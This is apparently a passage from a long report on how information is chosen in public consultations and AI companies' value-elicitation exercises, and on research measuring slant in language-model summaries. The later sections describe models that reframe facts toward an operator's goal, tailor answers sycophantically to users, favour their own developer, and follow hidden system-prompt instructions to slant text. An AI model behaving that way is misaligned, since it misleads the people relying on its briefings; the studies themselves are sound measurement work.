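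Several people checked the assembly without examining whether its information was balanced. Parliament had told de Groot and Koekkoek to follow the process and stay out of the content, so that politicians would not steer it. They concluded that the process had been transparent and orderly. A critic also filed a complaint about the content, but according to Wynia's Week's *Doorgestoken kaart*, the person who assessed it considered only whether the organisers had followed the correct procedure. The complaint then went to the Ombudsman. A published list of every expert members asked for, with the reason for each refusal, would have let outsiders judge the accusation.

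An assembly's advice depends on more than the choice of witnesses. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy*, which compares a deliberative process with an online tool, finds that experts also had significant roles in design choices and in formulating the recommendations. It concludes that climate policy requires so much technical knowledge that strong involvement and some steering by experts are hard to avoid.

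### Whether the public trusts information that participants chose

Jacobs and colleagues ran a survey experiment about the Dutch assembly with people who had not taken part in it. A randomly assigned half of the respondents read that the assembly's members had decided which information they received and which experts to invite. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. The experiment tests whether the first description makes people trust the experts' information more. The researchers suspected that people might see experts picked by the organisers as a way to steer the process. Their conference abstract describes this design but reports no results.

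A positive result would give governments a practical reason to let members choose, but it would not show that the members had chosen well, because respondents in both groups read about the same assembly and the same experts. A description that increased trust in good information would presumably do the same for bad information.

### Participants who write the briefing for everyone else

In Oregon, participants write a briefing for other voters. The state's Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 randomly selected voters to examine a proposed law before a public vote on it. Over four or five days, they hear from supporters and opponents and question background experts. They then write a single page with their main findings and the best arguments for and against the law. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

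The writers have no campaign to run, and they have watched each side attack the other's claims. They also know what confused them on the first day, while a professional may have forgotten what confuses beginners. The page can have a large effect. John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch evaluated the 2010 review of a law on prison sentences and found much lower support for the law among voters who had read the page than among those who had not.

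However, the panel can work only with what it hears, and other people largely decide what it hears. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2014 review of a proposal to ban genetically modified crops in Jackson County. The 20 panellists heard three advocates for the ban and two against it. The supporters came from the official campaign, but the organisers had to find the opponents themselves. In some other reviews, the advocates chose additional witnesses. Organisers also had particular difficulty finding neutral witnesses, and the advocates questioned the neutrality of those the organisers found.

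Voters who read the page may not know how the organisers found these people. If the opponents in Jackson County had overlooked a strong argument, the panel might never have heard it, but the page would still have had a section for each side.

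## Where AI companies' public-input exercises choose the information

AI companies that ask the public how their products should behave face the same choices about information as the organisers of polls and assemblies, and a few more. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should remember what a user told it last week. Its value-elicitation pipeline might have seven steps:

1. *Question.* Somebody decides to ask about memory rather than, say, advertising.
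2. *Options.* Somebody writes the possible answers, such as "always", "never" and "only with permission".
3. *Briefing.* Somebody explains how the memory works and gives arguments for and against it.
4. *Examples.* Somebody writes sample chatbot answers for participants to compare, or starting statements for them to vote on.
5. *Moderation.* Somebody decides which of the participants' own contributions the others will see.
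6. *Aggregation.* Somebody turns hundreds of answers into one result.
7. *Use.* Somebody decides whether the result becomes a product feature, a written rule or training data.

The company normally makes the first and last decisions. It may share the others with a university or non-profit, or use software for part of them. Steps 4 and 5 belong to the briefing in the broad sense, because sample answers show participants what a chatbot could do, and participants can't learn from statements that a moderator has removed.

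### Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta has held public consultations called Community Forums since 2022. It ran the 2023 forum on AI chatbots with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in this online deliberative poll over a weekend in October.

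Meta chose the four countries and sets the agenda of its forums, looking for topics that are significant, difficult and broader than a single product. It develops the briefing with Stanford and other outside experts. In 2023 an advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions, so those experts might well have overlooked anything the committee had missed in the document.

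Participants considered 38 proposals, with background material and arguments for and against. Stanford's software moderated the small-group video discussions. It managed the queue of speakers, took each group through the proposals and their pros and cons, and helped the group write questions for the experts.

Three of the proposals concerned memory. They differed on whether chatbots should use past conversations "to offer the best user experience" even if the user doesn't know, only if the user knows, or only if the user knows and can see and delete the history. All three mention a benefit to the user. A designer could just as accurately have described the feature as the company keeping a record of what people tell its chatbot.

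After deliberating, 74.5% of US participants supported the second version and 78% the third, but 64.6% also agreed that chatbots should prioritise standardised responses that do not rely on user data. A sponsor can select which results to report, as well as what goes into the fact pool. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations when users know about it, but leaves out the majority for standardised responses.

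A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without seeing the briefing or attending the event. Average US support for the proposal to use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points among participants, on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.37 points in the control group. The forum therefore probably caused only about 0.6 points of the drop.

Chang and colleagues compared the change in participants' opinions with the change in the control group's on 36 ratings in each country. The difference was significant on 11 ratings in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in each country. The forum clearly changed some opinions in Spain, but the evidence for the United States is weaker.

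### Whether the forum made Americans more positive about AI

The share of US participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% before the forum to 54.4% afterwards, a net gain of about 18 people out of 393. Chang and colleagues write that a majority in every country saw AI positively, and that more did after deliberating. The United States had a majority only afterwards, although 49.8% is hardly different from 50% in a sample of this size.

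The share rose significantly in all four countries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group only on the policy proposals, so we don't know whether the control group also became more positive about AI. On the proposal about secretly using past conversations, the control group's opinion also fell, by more than a third as much as the participants' did.

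Some participants may have changed their minds because they tried a chatbot. The share of US participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, a rise of about 46 people. If 18 of them liked it enough to change their answer, that would account for the whole shift in answers. The invitation may have made them curious, in which case the forum would still have caused the shift indirectly, but not through the arguments in the briefing.

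The briefing does not seem to have been promotional. The share of US participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69%, one of the largest changes in the survey. Participants apparently learned about this flaw and still became slightly more positive about the technology overall.

Even if the forum caused the whole increase, the increase would be the effect of one briefing on one set of questions. Participants spent the weekend discussing how a chatbot should treat its user, which makes a well-designed chatbot easy to imagine. If they had discussed the jobs AI might replace, they might have finished below 49.8%. The page announcing the event, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, lists worker displacement among the risks, but none of the 12 groups of proposals dealt with it.

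Meta's name was also in the title of the event. Participants in every country rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, and people who have enjoyed a weekend as a company's guests may give more favorable answers about its industry. Stanford could test this by running the same event for two randomly assigned groups and telling only one of them who was paying.

The figures therefore show only that US participants were somewhat more positive about AI after the forum than before it, not that Americans in general would become more positive if they knew more.

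### What the sponsor gains

Meta has a conflict of interest because it pays for the forums and would benefit more from some answers than others. Its academic partners know that companies' interests can differ from the public's. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that developers may neglect ethical problems "for the sake of market competition and profit", and presents the forum as a way to bring in ordinary people's views.

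Some of the 2023 results are reassuring. Participants in all four countries became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling users, and a company that wanted more user data would not try to produce that result. Stanford published it along with the results that Meta might prefer.

A sponsor can influence a forum more easily by choosing the subject, even in good faith. None of the 2023 proposals covered whether Meta should train its models on users' posts, or who should pay when a chatbot's advice harms someone. Participants could have been free to criticise everything on the agenda without discussing these questions.

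The next forum, in October 2024, asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences". An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, with a control group of 1,033. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can control this, and preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones.

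Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", and links this to the "personal superintelligence" that the company wants to build. But the question was how agents should personalise, which assumes that they should. Participants could still reject particular kinds of personalisation, much as members of the Dutch climate assembly could reject particular ways of living differently. A briefing for this question would have had less reason to describe the advantages of an agent that knows nothing about its user.

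Adding sponsors does not necessarily balance their interests. In November 2025 Stanford ran a forum on AI agents with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profits vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some also answered questions on the expert panels.

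One of these non-profits was the Collective Intelligence Project, which argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that AI labs should not decide alone how agents develop. It also advised the companies and ran surveys whose findings Stanford planned to use in the forum. An organisation that thinks the public should have more power over AI companies is a useful check on them, but this one was checking a briefing for a project it had helped to shape.

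The six companies compete, but they all stand to gain if people let agents shop, pay and work for them, so none had an obvious reason to argue that people would be better off without agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the forum to prospective partners and the public as a way to "improve product market fit" and build trust with users. Companies have good reason to pay for both, but organizers could achieve both without asking whether people want agents at all.

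Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. A payment company could quote the finding about approval and leave out the wariness about financial tasks.

Sponsored forums also have an advantage over independent ones, since a company is more likely to use answers it has paid for. Stanford has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

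### Starting statements and moderation at Anthropic

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a method without experts or group discussions. It trains its models partly with *Constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write another.

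Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes this exercise as gathering 1,000 people "to draft a constitution". The participants wrote most of the raw material, but the organisers decided what participants saw at the start and what happened to their suggestions afterwards.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers wrote 21 *starting statements* so the first visitors would have something to vote on. These statements also showed participants what a suitable rule looks like. If they were all about polite and honest answers, for example, few participants might think to propose a rule about what the company does with their conversations.

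The public submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 35 per person. The average participant therefore voted on only a small share of the statements, and the software selected which ones.

The organisers removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible before other participants could vote on them. Feasibility is harder to judge than nonsense. For example, if someone wrote that a chatbot should always explain exactly how it reached its answer, an engineer might reject this as impossible. The company's engineers are the best people to ask, but they have an interest in calling an expensive demand infeasible.

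After the vote, the organisers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions, merged similar ones and rewrote them in the form the training method requires. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. This could mean that the public and the staff largely agree, or that the starting statements led participants towards ideas the staff already had. Repeating the exercise with different starting statements would help separate the two explanations.

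### Example answers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about that size in August, with participants living in 19 countries.

OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed each participant between five and 20 of them. An AI model wrote four answers to each prompt, most of them to represent different opinions about how a chatbot should respond. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. They did not read the Spec or a briefing document.

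These four answers were most of what a participant learned about the possibilities. Someone who wanted a fifth kind of answer could describe it in writing but could not rank it first. This matters because models tend to write similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than models' responses did. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking its model for answers from different points of view, but the model still selected the points of view.

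OpenAI then had a second AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would close the gap, using an automated search and a researcher who read the responses. Company reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and OpenAI did not show participants the final wording.

OpenAI's reviewers also considered wider risks that participants had not been asked to think about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that participants ranked answers containing erotica, for example, without weighing children's safety. The study therefore collected something close to raw preferences from the public, and the company considered the missing information itself afterwards. A deliberative poll would have given participants these considerations and let them decide how much each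 one mattered.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers turned most of this material into a public dataset of about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria "may anchor responses", meaning that people may stay close to whatever they see first.

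The scoring formula gives the ready-made criteria a further advantage. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of +5. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion scores 10. If one of those people writes her own criterion and also rates it +5, it scores only 5, because nobody else saw it. Giving more weight to criteria with more raters is sensible, but the designer had decided in advance which criteria more than one person could rate.

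A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average favoured giving both sides so that the user can decide, but they also favoured taking a clear, one-sided stance. The short version keeps only the first criterion. AI models did part of this selection, with human review. A developer who used only the short version would not know that participants had favoured conflicting criteria.

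In a follow-up study with 982 people, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the scores reflect what people want, but only roughly.

### What the companies published and changed

Outsiders can judge a briefing only if they can read it. Stanford's report on the 2023 Meta forum includes the proposals and results but omits the pros and cons that participants read, where it would be easiest to steer their views. Stanford's announcements of the two later forums describe the process but don't include the briefings.

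| Exercise | What participants saw first | What the company says it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Starting statements, which the organisers published | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Meta forum, 2023 | A briefing, which is not in the results report | Chatbot memory, notifications and a default setting for agents |
| Meta forum, 2024 | A briefing, which is not in the announcement of results | No specific product named |
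| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | A briefing, which is not in the announcement of results | No specific product named |
| OpenAI's study, 2025 | Prompts and sample answers, with a public dataset | Wording of the Model Spec |
| CoVal, 2026 | Mostly the same prompts and answers, plus ready-made criteria in a public dataset | Nothing, since it only scored existing models |

Anthropic went furthest in using the results for training. It trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the first showed less social bias in a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this work and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

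Meta's plans became more modest over time. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta said it hoped the forum would inform its "modeling infrastructure". *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings by April 2024. Meta now credits the forum with influencing how chatbots remember and notify users, and with a more neutral default for agents. These are product design decisions, and Meta does not report training a model on the results. Its designers might have made the same decisions without the forum.

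OpenAI said it would include the changes it had adopted in the next version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a shared framework for training and evaluation, so new wording can affect later models. But the 2025 study did not test whether the changes affected any model's behavior.

### Leike's proposal to train on deliberation

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, suggested a more direct route from deliberation to training in March 2023. Leike (2023), in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean version of his post *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, describes four steps:

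1. The developer collects questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions with the help of AI assistants, and the developer records them.
3. The developer trains a model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and opinions.
4. The model simulates a discussion of a new question among many such people, and a voting rule or a compromise produces the answer.

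Leike wanted a cheap way to simulate *mini-publics*, a general term for citizens' assemblies and juries. A real one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody could convene one for each of the millions of questions that arise in training. He would still use real people for important decisions and regularly check the simulations against them.

An AI model would also write the briefing. It would research each question and write a Wikipedia-style overview, as neutral as possible, that covers a range of arguments and any scientific uncertainty. Participants would read it and ask an AI assistant further questions. Leike's principle is that AI should do as much of the intellectual work as possible while people focus on supplying the values.

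This division is not entirely clean, since relevance depends partly on values. Leike acknowledges some of the difficulty, noting that Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral and that the assistants of 2023 were not yet truthful enough. He also asks how people who know nothing about a subject could start learning about it without being steered in a way that affects their final decision.

A slanted briefing would do more damage here than in an ordinary assembly, where it affects one set of recommendations. The model would learn from deliberations the briefing had influenced, and could repeat the slant on questions no human participant had discussed.

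Leike proposes rerunning the simulations with different participants and voting rules to see whether the answer changes. A developer could also keep the same simulated participants and give them a different overview of the same evidence. This would measure how sensitive the answer is to the briefing, and would cost much less than a second mini-public. The result would be only as good as the model's imitation of how people respond to new information, and Leike considered such imitation technically difficult at the time.

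## How language models select, order and frame evidence

Leike's plan depends on an AI model that can write a neutral overview of a disputed question. Like a human writing a briefing, the model has to choose what to include, what to emphasize, and how to order and frame the material. Researchers can study those choices in the text itself before testing how it affects readers.

Most tests of AI writing check for false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies the ways language models can deceive, and its categories include "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis.

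### The JANUS test

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested whether giving a model a goal changes how it presents a fixed set of facts. They used 160 invented scenarios, 20 in each of eight fields, including finance, health care and public policy. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers describe someone with a decision to make and an institution that wants a particular outcome. In one scenario, a family is considering a health insurance plan and an enrolment programme wants the family to join it.
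2. An AI model drafts three facts that favour the institution's goal and three that count against it. The researchers check and edit them.
3. The tested model receives the six facts in random order, without labels, and writes a short summary under a neutral *system prompt*. A system prompt is a set of instructions from whoever deploys the model, and users usually can't see it.
4. The same model gets the same facts in the same order, but the system prompt now says that it works for the institution and what the institution wants. The prompt does not ask it to mislead anyone.
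5. Another AI model matches each sentence to the facts it expresses and judges the wording. The researchers use the results to score both summaries.

The selection score is the share of favourable facts in the summary minus the share of adverse facts. If a summary includes *f* of the three favourable facts and *a* of the three adverse ones, its score is:

*S* = *f*/3 − *a*/3

A summary that keeps all three favourable facts and two of the three adverse ones scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The researchers find the effect of the goal by subtracting the neutral summary's score from the score of the summary written for the institution. If the neutral summary kept all six facts, it scores 0 and the effect is 1/3. If the neutral summary also dropped one adverse fact, the effect is 0, because the model would have left out an adverse fact anyway.

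Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 configurations of eight models, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Measure | What the score captures | Change when the model had a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts | −0.004 to +0.031 |
| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts, minus share about adverse facts | −0.028 to +0.146 |
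| Ordering | Share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact comes first | +0.035 to +0.171 |
| Lost numbers | Share of the original figures missing from the summary | −0.005 to +0.039 |
| Framing | Average wording score, from −1 (against the goal) to +1 (for it) | +0.146 to +0.305 |

Selection hardly changed, but framing moved towards the goal in all 12 configurations, by 0.20 on average. This is equivalent to rewording one fact in five from neutral to favourable. The ordering score rose by 0.11 on average. Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, so in a typical summary about one pair was reordered to put the favourable fact first.

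For example, the two insurance summaries both contain all six facts but word them differently. The neutral one gives the most the family could have to pay in a year as "$8,900", while the one written for the enrolment programme has "just $8,900". The second summary also uses the phrase "emergency safety net" for the plan's out-of-network cover, which applies only in listed emergencies.

Checking only whether a summary includes every fact would miss most of the distortion. Of the summaries written for an institution, 93% included all six facts, compared with 97% of the neutral ones. Even when both summaries included all six, favourable facts came earlier in the summary written for the institution than in the neutral one, by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 12 configurations.

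*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that omissions are also hard to find, because an omitted fact leaves no text to check. Its method replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the likelihood the model assigns to the summary. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably left the fact out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at telling covered facts from omitted ones. But someone has to decide which facts to test, and the method is not designed to detect framing by a word like "just".

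### How far the JANUS results apply to briefings

JANUS probably understates how much models select from the evidence. It gives the model six short facts, which fit easily into a summary, so the model has little need to leave any out. A briefer with 600 facts and two pages has to omit most of them. Because JANUS supplies the facts, it also does not test which ones a model would find by itself.

The direction of the framing result is more certain than its size. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, which gave the same score as a human checker in 79 of 100 cases. When Giannouris and colleagues had a larger model judge the summaries from two of the tested models, the measured framing effect was bigger, and for one of them it rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Human annotators also rated summaries with high distortion scores as misleading more often than those with low scores.

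Most of the tested configurations used older models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, and newer models may behave differently. But larger models were not consistently more neutral, nor were models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, average distortion rose from 0.064 to 0.114 in DeepSeek v4 and fell from 0.078 to 0.067 in Qwen3-32B.

Instructing two models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them reduced the framing effect by almost two thirds, even though the institution's goal was still in the prompt. A designer who wants a fair briefing can add such an instruction with almost no effort.

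### Matched requests about opposing sides

Because JANUS subtracts the neutral score, it cannot detect a slant already in the neutral summary. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, looks for this kind of slant by giving a model the same request about subjects on opposite sides of politics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model might have to argue that gun control is good, and then that Second Amendment rights are good. Combining the 50 pairs with five wordings and four judgments (good, bad, right and wrong) gives 1,000 pairs of requests.

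Another AI model acts as judge and gives two scores:

- *Sentiment Consistency* is how similarly the model writes about the two sides. The judge compares the answers using a list of 38 techniques, such as burying a fact in the middle of a paragraph, or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it.
- *Helpfulness Consistency* is how fully the model does what the user asked. The judge rates each answer separately, and the score is the average.

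A model could raise the first score by hedging every answer until it said almost nothing, but it would score low on helpfulness. It could raise the second score by writing propaganda for whichever side the user named, but the judge would penalize the rhetoric.

Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency does not compare how helpful a model is with left-wing and right-wing requests. A model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score about 50%, and so would a model that half-helped with every request.

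Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad something was, and the researchers rewarded the model for direct, substantive answers. The other half asked it to describe a political topic. For each topic, another model wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Qwen3-14B received the highest reward for a useful answer that the judge placed midway between the two.

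| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a system prompt asking for even-handedness | 50.8% | 52.4% |

After training, the small model beat all seven leading models in the comparison on both scores. It also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of whether a model treats opposing requests comparably, which the helpfulness score does not measure. The system prompt Anthropic uses on its website made Claude Opus 4.7's rhetoric more even but its answers less helpful.

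These scores depend on the judge. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 for the final scores, so the model was not trained on the final judge's ratings. They repeated the grading with three other judges. The trained model came first each time, but its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45% to 62%. All four judges are language models using the same list of techniques, so they could all miss the same bias. For example, if they all rated a mildly left-wing account of gun control as neutral, comparing their scores would not reveal the error.

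The midpoint between two slanted answers is also a questionable target. If the right-wing example is milder than the left-wing one, the midpoint leans left, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit this lean. Even a perfectly placed midpoint can be wrong about the facts. One of their pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet, and if the health evidence is stronger for one, an honest writer should not sound equally confident about both. Balance by weight has the same problem, since it made a strong case for closing the main street look no better than the case against it.

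Someone commissioning a briefing would find the test most useful for checking the arguments. If a designer asks a model for the three best arguments on each side of a gun law, it might write three forceful arguments for one side and three heavily qualified ones for the other. Both sides would have the same number of arguments, but the survey experiments on competing frames suggest that readers would be drawn to the side with the stronger ones.

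### Why neutrality can only be approximate

The choice of midpoint is part of a more general difficulty. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. A moderate view is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can look like taking a side. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

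They also give two technical reasons. People with their own biases produce and select the training data. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. A model can refuse to answer, which is fair but useless in a briefing. It can present every reasonable viewpoint, but someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and a long list may overwhelm readers. It can label its own bias, which informs readers but doesn't remove the bias. Developers can also publish information about a model's leanings, or the public can consult several models with different leanings.

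When the researchers tested some of these approaches, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. The first figure only measures whether several viewpoints were present. A model can include every viewpoint and still favour one side through order and wording, as JANUS found with facts.

Neutrality may not be enough for a fair process. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) treats the matter partly as one of power, including who controls what evidence people see and how it is framed. Even if a model gave a town's residents a balanced briefing, they could reasonably ask why the mayor's office wrote the prompt.

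### Slant from adapting to the user

Two of the eight approximations conflict. Under *uniform neutrality*, a model gives everyone the same answer, whatever it knows about them, while under *reflective neutrality* it mirrors each user's leanings. Reflective neutrality might suit a personal assistant, but in a preference-elicitation exercise it would give each participant a different briefing, making their answers hard to compare.

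Current models adapt their answers to the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that strongly divide Americans by party. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the prompt said that the user was a conservative Republican. It rose to 85–93%, a smaller change, when the prompt said that the user was a progressive Democrat.

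The models may have been adapting their answers to an assumed user even when the prompt did not identify one. When asked which answer the user wanted to hear, 75% of the time they chose the one that Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the models' apparent left-wing lean comes from adapting answers to suit an imagined researcher.

The choice of words can have a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, for example "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

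*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some responded more to a user's stated opinion and others more to a label such as a party affiliation. Removing only one of these cues may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

These studies mostly measured which position a model took. A model could change its stated opinion and still supply the same facts, so the studies are only indirect evidence about briefings. The risk is clearest when a chatbot answers participants' questions, because a juror who asks about "the war on motorists" may get a different account of the street closure from one who asks about "safer streets". Giving everyone the same written briefing avoids this, although whoever requests the briefing still has to choose how to word the request.

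### Slant from training

A model can also favour one side regardless of who is asking, because of the text and feedback its developer trained it on. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, and that prompts in Chinese produce more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same prompts in English.

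The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of state-media articles, also cites earlier experiments showing that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media makes models more favourable to the Chinese government. An international forum that had a model write its briefing separately in each language could therefore unintentionally give participants in different countries different slants.

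A model may also favour the company that made it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user mention a possible investment in an AI company and ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

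Another of their tests comes closer to measuring which facts a model finds by itself. A user considering a move to a less interesting job asks for research papers on how much interesting work matters. The researchers measured how strongly the answers endorsed interesting work, and whether this changed with the companies involved. The results resembled those for the bubble question, and most models never mentioned any bias. The effects in these studies are often small, but they matter to an AI company that uses its own model to brief the public on how to regulate AI.

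### Slant from the operator's instructions

The *operator* is the organisation that deploys a model, which may not be the company that trained it. JANUS shows that an ordinary business goal in the system prompt is enough to change a summary. An operator can also explicitly request a slant. While preparing training examples, Phan and colleagues gave four leading models system prompts that requested a hidden left-wing or right-wing slant. Three produced clearly different versions on at least 94% of topics, while GPT-5.5 did so on only 12%.

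Participants usually can't check the system prompt for such instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and many models have instructions not to reveal them. Some companies publish theirs, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure. *Position is Power* (2025) found that demographic information biased models' descriptions of people more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, so the system prompt may deserve the closest inspection.

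Users can sometimes counteract an instruction they cannot see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied 12 models whose operators had told them to recommend sponsored products. A short request from the user removed the instruction's effect in every model, but not when the products were harmful. A participant in a public consultation would also need a reason to suspect the briefing before making such a request.

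Someone who notices a slant in a model's answers may still be unable to tell where it came from. Suppose a model describes a new regulation as consumer protection in half its answers and as a burden on business in the other half. An operator can make the split 80 to 20 without retraining the model by multiplying the probability of the first description by 1.6 and of the second by 0.4 each time it answers. Another company could train a model that produces the same split without any adjustment. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that no one can tell two such systems apart from their outputs alone. The paper shows that this kind of hidden adjustment is possible, but does not show that any company uses it.

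Publishing the system prompt would rule out one explanation for a slant, but the operator could still have adjusted the probabilities or chosen which documents the model searches. The remedy depends on the source of the slant. A designer who wrongly blamed the model's training might switch to another company's model, copy over the system prompt that caused the slant, and get the same result.

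## What AI-written briefings do to the values people report

A slant in a model's text matters to preference elicitation only if it changes people's answers. JANUS and similar tests examine only the text, so they can't show whether answers change. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured this effect in 200 American adults, using three commercial models.

Participants worked through three real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner prefers to live. The experiment had three rounds:

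1. Everyone read a dilemma, wrote advice to the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. No AI was involved.
2. Everyone got a new dilemma. Before writing advice, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The system prompt told the model to help them think, and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Everyone then answered a second set of questions about values.
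3. Everyone did the same for a third dilemma, again without AI.

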